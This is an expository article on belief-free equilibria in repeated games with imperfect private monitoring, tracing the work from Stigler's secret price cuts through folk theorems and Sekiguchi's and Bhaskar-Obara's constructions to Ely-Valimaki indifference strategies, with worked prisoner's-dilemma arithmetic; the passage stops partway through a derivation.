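# Belief-free equilibrium in repeated games with imperfect monitoring

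## Repeated games and the problem of private signals

A belief-free equilibrium is a combination of strategies for a repeated game in which each player's strategy stays optimal whatever the other players have privately seen. A repeated game models a long relationship in which the same players meet period after period and can base today's behaviour on what they have observed so far. *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Ely, Hörner and Olszewski, 2004), a draft of the article they published the following year, defined the concept for relationships in which each side has only its own unreliable evidence about the other's conduct. Theorists had struggled for years with such relationships, of which the standard example is a cartel.

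### Secret price cuts

*A Theory of Oligopoly* (Stigler, 1964) examines how firms that have agreed on a high price can police the agreement. A firm gains by secretly breaking it, so the agreement holds only if the other firms can detect a price cut and respond to it. They cannot rely on buyers to report discounts, because buyers often invent lower offers to see what a seller will do. Each firm observes its own sales, but when it loses customers, it cannot tell whether a rival has undercut the price or the customers left for other reasons.

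Stigler treated the detection of secret price cuts as a statistical problem. A firm in his model becomes suspicious when it loses unusually many old customers and one rival gains unusually many of them, with thresholds that chance alone would cross about one time in ten. He calculated how much business a cheat could take without crossing these thresholds. With two sellers and 20 established buyers, 95 per cent of whom would normally return to their supplier, a secret price cutter can add about 6.9 per cent to his sales undetected. With 400 buyers the figure is 1.5 per cent, because random gains and losses of customers average out over more buyers. A firm can also average over time, but *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2016) notes that a firm with falling sales has to wait many weeks to distinguish cheating from bad luck, longer if its sales are naturally erratic, and that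 a hasty accusation may set off a price war.

Private signals make cheating hard to punish as well as hard to detect. Suppose two firms each see only their own sales, and firm 1 has a bad week. Firm 2 does not know this, so if firm 1 retaliates with a price cut, firm 2 sees its own sales drop and cannot tell whether the cause is cheating, punishment or bad luck. To decide whether to retaliate, firm 1 has to guess what firm 2 has seen and how firm 2 will interpret what happens next.

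### The prisoner's dilemma, played repeatedly

The simplest model of the two firms is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates (C) by keeping to the agreed price or defects (D) by cutting it. *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Olszewski, 2007) uses the payoffs below, with player 1's payoff first in each cell.

| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
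| **Player 1: C** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Olszewski chose these payoffs to keep the arithmetic simple. Defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the opponent does, and the opponent's cooperation adds 2 whether the player cooperates or defects. If the players meet only once, both defect and get 1 each. This is a Nash equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing only his own behaviour.

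This one-period game is the stage game, and the players repeat it without end. They discount the future with a factor δ between 0 and 1, the weight on next period's payoff relative to this period's. If a player earns g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on, his discounted average payoff is

(1 − δ)(g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts the total back on the scale of the stage game, so a payoff of 2 in every period is worth exactly 2. A player's private history consists of his past actions and the signals he has received about the opponent. His strategy assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each such history.

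Now let each player see exactly what the other did. Both adopt the strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate as long as nobody has ever defected, and after any defection defect for ever. If they keep to it, each earns 2. A player who defects earns 3 today and 1 in every later period, which comes to

(1 − δ) × 3 + δ × 1 = 3 − 2δ.

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.9, cheating yields 1.2. The threat to defect forever is credible because a player whose opponent will always defect can do no better than defect too. No threat could be harsher, because a player can always secure 1 by defecting in every period. Permanent cooperation is therefore impossible in this game if δ is below 1/2.

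Many other payoffs also become possible. A payoff pair is feasible if it is a weighted average of the payoff pairs in the table's four cells. It is individually rational if each player gets at least 1, the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold him. The pairs that meet both conditions form a four-sided region with corners (1, 1), (2, 2), (2.5, 1) and (1, 2.5). The players can get (2.5, 1), for instance, if they both cooperate half the time and player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates the other half. A pair is efficient if no other feasible pair is better for one player without being worse for the other. The efficient pairs in the region lie on the two edges that run from (2, 2) to (2.5, 1) and from (2, 2) to (1, 2.5).

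A folk theorem is a result that sufficiently patient players can reach, in equilibrium, every feasible payoff that gives each of them more than his guaranteed minimum. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew a version of it long before anyone published one. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved it for players who discount the future and who must find it worthwhile to carry out their threats. After a deviation in a two-player game, each player holds the other down to his minimum for a fixed number of periods. With three or more players, the proof needs an extra condition on the payoffs so that the group can reward those who punished the deviator. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible in equilibrium, but so is nearly any other outcome, and it gives no reason to expect one over another.

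### What the players see

All of this assumed perfect monitoring, in which the players observe each other's actions. Under public monitoring they instead observe a common signal, which may be noisy. *Repeated Games II* (Levin, 2006) uses a well-known example, the 1984 model by Edward Green and Robert Porter. In that model, firms choose their output in secret and all observe a market price that depends on both their output and random demand. Under private monitoring, each player receives a signal that the others do not see, as Stigler's firms do.

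Private monitoring is almost perfect if each player's signal is correct with probability close to 1. It is conditionally independent if, given the actions played, one player's signal carries no information about the other's. A slump that hits both firms at once breaks conditional independence, because a bad week for one firm is then evidence of a bad week for the other.

Private signals create a problem that noise alone does not, as the case of noisy public signals shows.

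### Why noisy public signals are manageable

Levin works through a prisoner's dilemma in which both players see the same signal, "good" or "bad". Put some numbers into it. Let the signal be good with probability 0.9 if both cooperate, 0.5 if exactly one does and 0.2 if neither does, and let δ = 0.95. The expected payoffs are those of the table above. Both players cooperate in the first period and after every good signal, and both defect after every bad one. Write G for the value of being in a cooperative period and B for the value of being in a punishment period. Then

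G = 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × (0.9G + 0.1B)

B = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (0.2G + 0.8B),

which gives G ≈ 1.716 and B ≈ 1.567. A player who defects in a cooperative period gets 3 today but lowers the chance of a good signal to 0.5, and his total falls to about 1.710. A player who cooperates in a punishment period gets about 1.560, less than the 1.567 he has by defecting. Neither deviation pays, so the plan is an equilibrium.

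The equilibrium can be checked with two equations and two comparisons, even though the game never ends and the signals are poor, because both players see every signal and so agree on which continuation follows. Levin points out that a player whose opponent responds only to public signals gains nothing by consulting his own private record, since it doesn't help him predict the opponent. A perfect public equilibrium is one in which all players condition only on public signals and play from every public history onward is a Nash equilibrium.

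This agreement makes the game recursive: the game that starts tomorrow is the same as the game that started today, and the players enter it with a shared understanding of where they stand. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, built a general method on this fact. They worked with sets of payoffs and left the strategies in the background. Take any bounded set W of payoff pairs. W generates a pair v if there are actions for today, and a rule that attaches to each public signal a continuation payoff from W, such that

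- v equals (1 − δ) times today's expected payoff plus δ times the expected continuation payoff, for each player;
- no player can raise this sum by choosing a different action today.

A set W is self-generating if it generates all of its members. Every member is then an equilibrium payoff, because players can start from any v in W and play the actions that go with it. Whatever signal arrives, the promised continuation payoff is also in W, so there are actions and promises that deliver it, and the argument repeats in every later period. The set of all perfect public equilibrium payoffs is the largest self-generating set. In the noisy example, the two pairs (1.716, 1.716) and (1.567, 1.567) form a self-generating set. Under perfect monitoring, the pairs (2, 2) and (1, 1) form one if δ ≥ 1/2, by the same calculation as for grim trigger.

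In the noisy example, the players get 1.716 each instead of the 2 they would like, because bad signals occur by chance and trigger undeserved punishments. Much of this loss arises because, when both players are meant to cooperate, a defection by either one has the same effect on the signal, so any punishment falls on both. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves a folk theorem for public monitoring. Its central condition is that, for any two players, there is some pattern of play at which the signal distinguishes a deviation by one from a deviation by the other. The players can then punish the suspected deviator by transferring future payoff to his partner, which wastes little. With two actions each, Levin's version of the condition requires at least three possible signals. Exact efficiency is still usually unattainable, but patient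 players can come as close to it as they like.

So by the mid-1990s noise as such was well understood.

### What private signals destroy

Under private monitoring, each player sees a signal that the others do not. The usual equilibrium concept is sequential equilibrium, due to David Kreps and Robert Wilson. After every private history, a player's strategy must be optimal given his beliefs about what the others have seen and done, and those beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The difficulty lies in working out these beliefs. When every signal is possible after every action, sequential equilibrium adds little to the requirements of Nash equilibrium. *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2005) notes that every Nash equilibrium then has an equivalent sequential equilibrium.

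Suppose each signal reports the opponent's action correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the other player's signal. Both players follow a private version of grim trigger, cooperating until they see a bad signal and then defecting forever. After seeing a signal, player 1 has to judge how likely it is that player 2 is still cooperating.

| Signals player 1 has seen | His next action under the rule | Probability that player 2 is still cooperating |
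|---|---|---|
| good | C | 0.90 |
| bad | D | 0.90 |
| good, good | C | 0.89 |
| good, bad | D | 0.45 |
| bad, good | D | 0.10 |
| bad, bad | D | 0.05 |

In the fourth row, for example, both players cooperate in period 1. Player 2 receives a false alarm with probability 0.1, so he cooperates in period 2 with probability 0.9. Player 1 then sees a bad signal. Either player 2 cooperated and the signal was wrong (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), or player 2 had switched to defection and the signal was right (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09), so the two are equally likely. But player 2 could also have received a false alarm in period 2, which lowers the probability that he is still cooperating from 0.5 to 0.45.

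After one good and one bad signal, player 1's belief is 0.45 or 0.10, depending on which came first. His belief also depends on his own actions, because after an early bad signal he has been defecting, and player 2 has probably noticed. Under the rule, he defects in four of the six rows, at beliefs that range from 0.05 to 0.90. Defection may not be the best choice at all of these beliefs, so each has to be checked.

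Player 2 is making the same calculation about player 1. The table assumed that player 2 follows the rule, but whether he would want to depends on what he believes player 1 has seen. To justify the assumption, player 1 must therefore ask what player 2 thinks player 1 saw, and so on through higher levels of belief. The number of possible private histories also grows exponentially. With two actions and two signals, a player has 4 after one period, 16 after two and more than a million after ten.

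Phelan and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Beliefs and Private Monitoring*, stress that checking for equilibrium is difficult even with the simplest games and strategies, including tit-for-tat, because incentives must be checked at infinitely many histories, and each check needs its own belief. They partly solve this problem for strategies that a machine with finitely many internal states could carry out. A player then needs beliefs only about the state of the opponent's machine, and it is enough to check the most extreme beliefs he could hold in each of his own states. Their method tests a proposed strategy but does not give the full set of equilibrium payoffs, which self-generation gives in the public case.

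Self-generation breaks down at its first step. The method attaches a continuation payoff to each signal, which works because everyone sees the signal. With private monitoring, the players have no common event to attach the payoff to. Phelan and Skrzypacz also explain that play after the first period is a correlated equilibrium rather than an equilibrium of the original game. The players act as if an outside device had sent each of them a private and possibly related instruction. Their private histories are that device, and it grows more complicated every period, so each period's problem is different from the last one and larger.

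Making signals even slightly private can destroy an equilibrium. Mailath and Morris took games with a public signal and gave each player a private copy that almost always agreed with the other's. For some parameter values, grim trigger is an equilibrium with the public signal but not with private copies, however rarely the copies differ.

Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, attributed the difficulty of private monitoring to the lack of common information and reported that little had been known about the subject until shortly before he wrote. A general two-player folk theorem, covering almost all private signal structures with enough distinct signals, came only in 2022, with Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*. Wolitzky (2024), in *Topics in Repeated Games*, sorts the earlier approaches by how they deal with beliefs. Some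 theorists tracked beliefs directly, while others let the players make public announcements or kept to signals that were almost public. Ely and colleagues considered only strategies whose optimality does not depend on beliefs, and for these they recovered a recursive method called strong self-generation. Wolitzky calls this class of equilibria "fairly small".

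## Early results, 1991 to 2002: the failure of simple punishments and the tracking of beliefs

Work on private signals among players who discount the future began with a negative result. Matsushima (1991), in *On the theory of repeated games with private information*, gave an example in which players observe each other almost perfectly, yet their only reasonable equilibrium in pure strategies is to repeat the one-period equilibrium forever, which in the prisoner's dilemma means always defecting.

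### Why a player ignores a bad signal

Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above, each signal is correct with probability q = 0.95, independently of the other player's signal, and δ = 0.6. A pure strategy prescribes one action after every private history. Suppose both players' strategies prescribe cooperation in period 1, and player 1 then sees a bad signal.

Player 1 knows player 2's strategy, so he knows that player 2 cooperated and that the bad signal is an error. What player 2 does next depends on the signal player 2 saw. Since player 1 cooperated, he thinks it 95 per cent likely that player 2 saw a good signal. The errors are independent, so he would think the same if his own signal had been good. His signal therefore doesn't help him predict what player 2 will do, and any plan that is best for him after a good signal is also best after a bad one.

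If we also assume that a player ignores information that makes no difference to his payoff, then player 1 behaves the same way after both signals, and so does player 2. Since neither will react to what the other did in period 1, each should choose the action that gives him the highest payoff in that period. Play in period 1 must therefore be an equilibrium of the stage game, and the same reasoning applies to period 2 and every later period.

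Grim trigger fails for this reason. If player 2 follows it and player 1 sees a bad first signal, player 1 expects a payoff of 1.83 from continuing to cooperate as if the signal had been good and 1.78 from starting the punishment, so he does not punish. *The Analogical Foundations of Cooperation* (2021) points out that more precise monitoring does not help, because a player who is sure of his opponent's cooperation will attribute even a very rare bad signal to noise. At δ = 0.6, grim trigger is an equilibrium with perfect monitoring but not with q = 0.999.

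Several assumptions carry the argument, and each of them can fail:

- The players use pure strategies. If player 2 sometimes defected at random, a bad signal would be evidence that he had.
- The signals are conditionally independent. If errors tended to strike both players at once, a bad signal would suggest that player 2 had seen one too.
- Every signal is possible after every action. If some signal could follow only a defection, a player who received it could not blame noise.
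- The players have no public signal and cannot talk.
- They ignore information that is irrelevant to their payoffs. A player with a single best plan does this automatically. A player with several equally good plans could let the signal choose among them, and only this assumption stops him.

The last assumption seems harmless, and Barton (2026), in *Purification and Perturbations of Communication and Repeated Games*, has revived it as a principle of rational behaviour. For a decade, though, the first was the more pressing difficulty. Sekiguchi (2000), in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*, recalls that theorists knew they had to use randomised strategies but had little idea which ones, and blames this for the field's slow progress.

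### Letting the players talk

In 1998 Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima, and separately Olivier Compte, avoided the problem by allowing communication. They published folk theorems for players who publicly announce what they have seen, so that everyone can base future play on the same announcements. The players must still be willing to report honestly. The usual solution is to make each player's report affect only the other players' future payoffs, so that he gains nothing by lying.

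*Moral Hazard and Private Monitoring* (Bhaskar and van Damme, 1997) describes two traders who exchange fruit twice. Each can send good fruit, send poor fruit or refuse to trade, and good fruit occasionally spoils on the way. They would like to send good fruit in the first round and deter cheating by threatening to refuse trade in the second. A trader who receives spoiled fruit could complain to his partner. But a refusal to trade hurts them both, and if the plan was for both to send good fruit, he believes that his partner did so and is satisfied with the fruit he received. He therefore keeps quiet, so his partner can safely send poor fruit. The same problem arises over any fixed number of rounds, because nobody would complain before the last round, so nobody would complain before the second-to-last round either, and so on.

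Firms in a cartel also have legal reasons not to meet and compare sales figures, so the case without communication, which Stigler had described, remained interesting.

### Defecting on purpose

Bhaskar and van Damme concluded that under private monitoring "cooperation requires defection". A player will punish a bad signal only if he thinks his opponent may have defected, and he can reasonably think that only if opponents sometimes defect.

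Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, used this idea to construct the first nearly efficient equilibrium for patient players with private signals. Each player secretly randomises once, before the game starts. With probability π he adopts grim trigger, and with probability 1 − π he defects forever.

The probability π must leave the opponent indifferent between the two plans. At q = 0.95 and δ = 0.6, a player's discounted average payoff depends on both players' plans as follows.

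| | Opponent: grim trigger | Opponent: permanent defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Player: grim trigger** | 1.898 | 0.588 |
| **Player: permanent defection** | 1.825 | 1.000 |

Grim trigger yields 0.073 more than permanent defection against an opponent who plays grim trigger, and 0.412 less against one who always defects. If the opponent plays grim trigger with probability π, the two plans are equally good when 0.073π = 0.412(1 − π), which gives π ≈ 0.85. Each player's expected payoff is then about 1.70.

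In *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (2000, published in 2002), Bhaskar and Obara noticed that π also determines what a player should do in the rest of the game. After any history, the opponent is either still playing grim trigger or defecting forever, because a player who starts with grim trigger can only continue with it or switch to permanent defection. A player therefore needs to know only μ, the probability that the opponent is still playing grim trigger. He should cooperate if μ is above π and defect if it is below. It remains to check that the signals move μ to the correct side of π.

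Suppose a player has cooperated and sees a bad signal. By Bayes' rule his new belief is

μ′ = μ(1 − q)q / [μ(1 − q) + (1 − μ)q].

The denominator is the total probability of a bad signal, and the extra q in the numerator is the probability that a cooperating opponent saw a good signal himself and will continue. After a good signal the belief becomes

μ′ = μq² / [μq + (1 − μ)(1 − q)].

In period 1, the probability that the opponent cooperates and the signal is bad is 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.0425, and the probability that the opponent defects and the signal is bad is 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.1425. After a bad signal, the opponent is therefore more than three times as likely to have defected as to have cooperated, and μ falls from 0.85 to 0.22. Without the initial randomisation, μ would have been 0.95 after the same signal. The table gives the belief after several other histories.

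| What the player has done and seen | Probability that the opponent is still on grim trigger | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated once, good signal | 0.94 | C |
| Cooperated once, bad signal | 0.22 | D |
| Cooperated twice, good signal then bad | 0.43 | D |
| Cooperated throughout, long run of good signals | 0.95 | C |
| The same long run, then one bad signal | 0.46 | D |
| Bad signal in period 1, then defected and saw a good signal | 0.04 | D |

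In the fifth row, one bad signal after dozens of good ones is enough to make the player think that the opponent has probably stopped cooperating. In his 2000 article, Sekiguchi explains this by counting errors. The latest signal may be wrong and the opponent still cooperating, or the opponent may have received a false alarm one period earlier and now be defecting, in which case the latest signal is right. Each case involves exactly one error, so the two are equally likely. In every other case the opponent is already defecting, so the probability of defection must exceed one half.

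This explanation does not work in period 1, because the opponent cannot have received a false alarm before then. Grim trigger on its own fails because a player has no reason to act on a bad signal in the first period, although he would act on one later. The initial randomisation fixes this problem. After the first period, false alarms create enough doubt on their own.

The last row shows why a player keeps defecting once he has begun. Even if his opponent was still cooperating, the opponent has very probably just seen a defection and is about to stop, so a good signal no longer leads the player to expect cooperation.

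### Patience and forgiveness

Patience makes cooperation harder to sustain here, although it normally makes it easier. At δ = 0.8, future cooperation is worth so much that a player prefers to keep cooperating whenever μ, his belief that the opponent is still cooperating, is above 0.39. One bad signal after a long run of good ones lowers μ only to 0.46, so he ignores it, and the opponent can cheat without being punished.

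Compte (2002), in *On failing to cooperate when monitoring is private*, proved that the problem affects all trigger strategies, under which a player who has started to defect never cooperates again. When the players are patient enough, every equilibrium in such strategies gives them payoffs arbitrarily close to their guaranteed minimum, which is 1 each here.

Some arithmetic makes the result plausible. If both players follow grim trigger at q = 0.95, each period has about a 0.90 probability of passing without a false alarm, so cooperation lasts about ten periods on average. Ten good periods add little to a very patient player's average payoff when the punishment that follows is endless. At δ = 0.99, two players who simply obeyed grim trigger would get an average payoff of 1.10. Compte's theorem also covers more lenient triggers, which go off only after many bad signals, provided the players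 are in equilibrium and never return to cooperation.

Patient players therefore need some way to return to cooperation. Sekiguchi, as well as Bhaskar and Obara, provided one using a device due to Glenn Ellison. The players divide the repeated game into separate games and take turns at them. With ten games, the first uses periods 1, 11, 21 and so on, the second uses periods 2, 12, 22, and nothing that happens in one affects the others. If δ = 0.95, the discount factor between successive rounds of the same game is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, and the equilibrium described above works in each game. A false alarm ends cooperation in one game, but the player goes on cooperating in the other nine, so his overall strategy is not a trigger strategy in Compte's sense.

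A public random event achieves the same effect more simply. At δ = 0.95, the players can agree to ignore the past and start again with probability 0.37 after each period. The history then matters in the next period only with probability 0.63, so the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.63 ≈ 0.60.

Both devices make punishments milder. Under perfect or public monitoring, harsh punishments support the most cooperation. But under this construction, a harsher threat makes cooperation more attractive, so the opponent must defect more often to keep the player indifferent at the start. In Bhaskar and van Damme's two-round trading game, punishments were too severe, so the randomised equilibrium stayed well short of efficiency even as the noise vanished. A public random event that sometimes let the traders forgive a bad delivery removed this inefficiency.

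Initial defections become rare when signals are accurate and the effective discount factor is suitably low. With perfect monitoring and δ = 1/2, a player is only just willing to cooperate with someone certain to reciprocate. When δ is just above 1/2, he must be nearly certain that the other player will reciprocate, so π is close to 1. If q = 0.99 and the effective discount factor is 0.52, then π is 0.96 and each player gets about 1.93. As q approaches 1, the payoff can come as close to 2 as desired.

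### How far the method reached

Sekiguchi's 1997 theorem applied only to prisoner's dilemmas whose payoffs met an additional condition. He had shown that a player should cooperate when nearly sure that the opponent will cooperate, and defect when nearly sure that the opponent will defect. Obara (1999), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, pointed out that this did not determine what to do at beliefs in between, and he worked out the answer. Bhaskar and Obara's threshold also determines what to do at those beliefs, which extends the near-efficiency result to every two-player prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is efficient, if monitoring is almost perfect and symmetric.

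For some prisoner's dilemmas, Bhaskar and Obara also approximated every feasible payoff that gives each player more than his guaranteed minimum. The hardest payoffs to reach are lopsided ones such as (2.5, 1). In their construction, player 1 defects at first while player 2 nearly always cooperates, until a public random event ends this phase. If player 1's last signal was good, he then treats player 2 as a cooperator and plays grim trigger. If it was bad, he defects forever. Player 2 cooperates during the first phase because doing so earns him player 1's cooperation afterwards. With the payoffs used here, δ = 0.6 and almost no noise, ending the phase with probability 2/3 after each period gives player 1 an average payoff of 2.5 and player 2 an average of 1.

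The proof works if the gain from defecting against a cooperator is at least as large as the loss from cooperating against a defector, and the signal errors meet a mild condition. In the game used here, both amounts are 1 and independent signals meet the condition. If the loss is larger, the proof needs signal errors so positively correlated that both players are at least as likely to err together as a given player is to err alone.

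This condition comes from the players' beliefs. During the lopsided phase player 1 defects for certain, so if player 2 sees a good signal, he knows it is wrong. His best next move depends on whether player 1's signal was probably wrong too, which depends on how the errors are correlated. Player 1 must account for player 2's choice when forming his own beliefs. Bhaskar and Obara therefore have to treat three cases separately.

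Correlation between the players' errors can even change the basic equilibrium. Suppose each player errs alone with probability 0.02 and both err together with probability 0.03, so each signal is still correct 95 per cent of the time. If both are certain to cooperate in the first period, a player who sees a bad signal thinks the opponent has probably seen one too, and the probability he assigns to the opponent continuing to cooperate falls to 0.4. At δ = 0.6 he is willing to punish, and plain grim trigger is an equilibrium without randomisation. It is not an equilibrium when errors of the same size are independent. Players using these strategies must therefore know how often their mistakes coincide, which is difficult to learn when neither sees the other's signals.

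More players make the beliefs harder to manage. With three, a player may suspect that one opponent has started to defect while the other is still cooperating, and he may prefer to keep cooperating so that the second does not defect too. Obara restored near-efficiency by assuming that the probability of any combination of signals depends only on how many errors it contains. A player who sees one bad signal then thinks others have probably seen bad signals too, and stops cooperating. Sekiguchi later applied the method to a model of barter in which each trader receives goods from one neighbour and supplies another.

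These extensions still relied on two plans, grim trigger and permanent defection. Bhaskar and Obara noted that a strategy with k continuations requires the opponent to track k − 1 probabilities, so strategies with more continuations quickly become harder to check. The near-efficiency theorems for the prisoner's dilemma also require nearly perfect signals, whereas the folk theorem for public monitoring holds signal quality fixed and varies only the players' patience. Michele Piccione, and Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki, removed the need to track beliefs by keeping each player indifferent between cooperating and defecting throughout the game.

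## 2002: keeping the opponent indifferent in the prisoner's dilemma

Sekiguchi's players, like those of Bhaskar and Obara, randomise once at the start and then use their beliefs to decide when to punish. Two articles in the same journal issue, Piccione's (2002) *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* and Ely and Välimäki's (1999) *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, made the players randomise in almost every period. Each player sets his probabilities so that the other earns the same total payoff by cooperating as by defecting, whatever the two of them have seen so far.

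An indifferent player does not need to make the inference that makes private monitoring so hard. Whether his opponent is about to cooperate affects how much he can expect to earn but not his choice, because his two actions are equally good in either case. He is therefore willing to punish a bad signal even when he is sure that it is an error. Matsushima had ruled out such behaviour by assumption. Critics find it fragile, and Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, shows that the resulting equilibria do not survive small changes in how potential opponents behave.

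The approach also makes ordinary dynamic programming usable again. A player's future payoff depends on the opponent's future actions, which depend on the opponent's private history. Ely and colleagues point out that this history can serve as the state. The player cannot see the state but does not need to, since the same plans are optimal in every state.

In his abstract, Piccione announces a "partial folk theorem" for almost-perfect monitoring. Ely and Välimäki prove the full folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma when the signals are accurate enough, even if they are independent. Olszewski later credited Piccione with the folk theorem too, and called Ely and Välimäki's proof substantially simpler. A machine with finitely many internal states and a way to randomise can carry out Ely and Välimäki's strategies, and two states are enough for mutual cooperation. Ichiro Obara independently found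 the same kind of strategy and used it in games with public signals.

### An example with one period of memory

Olszewski's version, for the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used so far, is even simpler. Each player remembers only his latest signal. He cooperates after a good signal and defects with probability β after a bad one.

Suppose player 1 considers defecting today. He gains 1 immediately, whatever player 2 is doing. With signal accuracy q, his defection raises the probability that player 2 sees a bad signal from 1 − q to q, an increase of 2q − 1. Player 2 responds to a bad signal by defecting with probability β, so her probability of defecting tomorrow rises by (2q − 1)β. If she does defect, player 1 loses 2, again whatever he himself is doing, and he discounts tomorrow's loss by δ. He is indifferent if the gain equals the expected loss:

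1 = 2δ(2q − 1)β, or β = 1/(2δ(2q − 1)).

With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.95, β is about 0.617. If player 1 defects, the probability of a bad signal rises by 0.9, so the probability that player 2 defects next period rises by 0.556. This lowers player 1's expected payoff next period by 1.11, a loss worth exactly 1 today.

Players have no signal before the first period, so each defects in that period with probability (1 − q)β, about 0.031. He would defect with the same probability in later periods against an opponent who always cooperates.

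Since player 1 is indifferent in every period, his equilibrium payoff is the same as if he always cooperated. Player 2 would then see a bad signal only by mistake, with probability 1 − q, and would defect with probability (1 − q)β. Player 1 gets 2 when she cooperates and 0 when she defects, so his average payoff is

2[1 − (1 − q)β],

or about 1.938 in the example, against 2 for perfect cooperation.

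The table shows player 1's payoff from today onward for each pair of actions the two players can take today.

| | Player 2 is about to cooperate | Player 2 is about to defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates today** | 1.944 | 1.744 |
| **Player 1 defects today** | 1.944 | 1.744 |

The rows are identical. If player 1 thinks player 2 will cooperate with probability μ, he expects 1.744 + 0.2μ from either action, so he doesn't need to know μ to choose between them.

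More elaborate deviations don't help player 1 either. Each defection brings a gain of 1 and an expected loss worth 1, regardless of what comes before or after, so every plan gives him the same total and it is enough to check one equation. For instance, if he defected in every period, he would earn about 2.938 in the first period and 1.827 in each later one, for a discounted average of 1.938 again.

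The calculation uses only the accuracy of each player's signal. Whether the players' errors tend to coincide mattered for belief-based strategies, but it does not matter here. A player who sees a bad signal may infer that his opponent has probably seen one too, but this gives him no reason to change his action.

Olszewski's strategy also needs only a small adjustment when monitoring becomes slightly noisy. At δ = 0.6, a fall in accuracy from 100 to 99.9 per cent undoes grim trigger, but in Olszewski's strategy β only has to rise from 0.833 to 0.835. Ely and Välimäki call their strategies "robust" to private monitoring in this sense. Olszewski's strategy can also give higher payoffs than Sekiguchi's mixture of grim trigger and permanent defection. At δ = 0.6 and q = 0.95, each player gets about 1.91 rather than 1.70.

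### How patient the players and how accurate the signals must be

Because β is a probability, it cannot exceed 1. The strategy therefore works only if

δ(2q − 1) ≥ 1/2.

If the players are too impatient or their signals too poor, even certain defection after a bad signal does not deter cheating. With perfect signals, the condition is δ ≥ 1/2, the same as for grim trigger under perfect monitoring. With noisy signals, the players need more patience, as the table shows. Its last column gives the average payoff the players approach as δ goes to 1.

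| Signal accuracy q | Lowest δ that works | Payoff of very patient players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.510 | 1.990 |
| 0.95 | 0.556 | 1.944 |
| 0.90 | 0.625 | 1.875 |
| 0.80 | 0.833 | 1.667 |
| 0.76 | 0.962 | 1.538 |
| 0.75 or less | none | – |

At an accuracy of 75 per cent or less, no amount of patience is enough.

Above the minimum δ, greater patience does not undermine the equilibrium, so the players need none of the devices that made grim trigger work for patient players. A false alarm leads to at most one period of undeserved defection, after which the player's action depends on the next signal. As δ rises, β falls towards 1/(2(2q − 1)), because players give future losses more weight and a milder response deters defection equally well.

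Patience alone doesn't bring full cooperation, however. Substituting for β, the average payoff is

2 − (1 − q)/(δ(2q − 1)).

At q = 0.95 the payoff stays below 1.945 for every δ. It approaches 2 only if the noise vanishes, that is, if q goes to 1. Belief-based strategies have the same limitation.

### The general prisoner's dilemma

A single equation was enough because the gain from defecting in Olszewski's game does not depend on the opponent's action. In most prisoner's dilemmas, player 1's gain varies with player 2's action, so how strongly player 2 responds to a bad signal must depend on what she played when the signal came.

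*Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016) sets out Ely and Välimäki's solution for payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + x, and the cooperator gets −y. Defecting instead of cooperating therefore gains a player x against a cooperator and y against a defector. Both x and y are positive, and x − y is less than 1, so taking turns exploiting each other is worse than cooperating.

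Each player is in one of two states. In state C he cooperates, and in state D he defects. In state C, a good signal leaves him there, and a bad signal moves him to state D with probability r. In state D, a bad signal leaves him there, and a good signal moves him back to state C with probability s. Let V_C be player 1's payoff from now on when player 2 is in state C, and V_D his payoff when she is in state D. The difference V_C − V_D is what he loses if she moves from C to D. Player 1 is indifferent in both states if four equations hold:

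V_C = (1 − δ) + δ[V_C − (1 − q)r(V_C − V_D)] (she cooperates, he cooperates)

V_C = (1 − δ)(1 + x) + δ[V_C − qr(V_C − V_D)] (she cooperates, he defects)

V_D = −(1 − δ)y + δ[V_D + qs(V_C − V_D)] (she defects, he cooperates)

V_D = δ[V_D + (1 − q)s(V_C − V_D)] (she defects, he defects)

The equations are linear if one treats the products r(V_C − V_D) and s(V_C − V_D) as unknowns alongside V_C and V_D. Subtracting the first from the second gives

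(1 − δ)x = δ(2q − 1)r(V_C − V_D).

The left side is today's gain from defecting, and the right side is the expected loss from making player 2 more likely to switch to state D. The other two equations give the same condition with y and s in place of x and r. The solution is

V_C = 1 − (1 − q)x/(2q − 1)

V_D = (1 − q)y/(2q − 1)

r = (1 − δ)x / [δ(2q − 1)(V_C − V_D)]

s = (1 − δ)y / [δ(2q − 1)(V_C − V_D)].

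Both r and s must be at most 1, which requires

δ[2q − 1 − (1 − q)(x + y) + max(x, y)] ≥ max(x, y).

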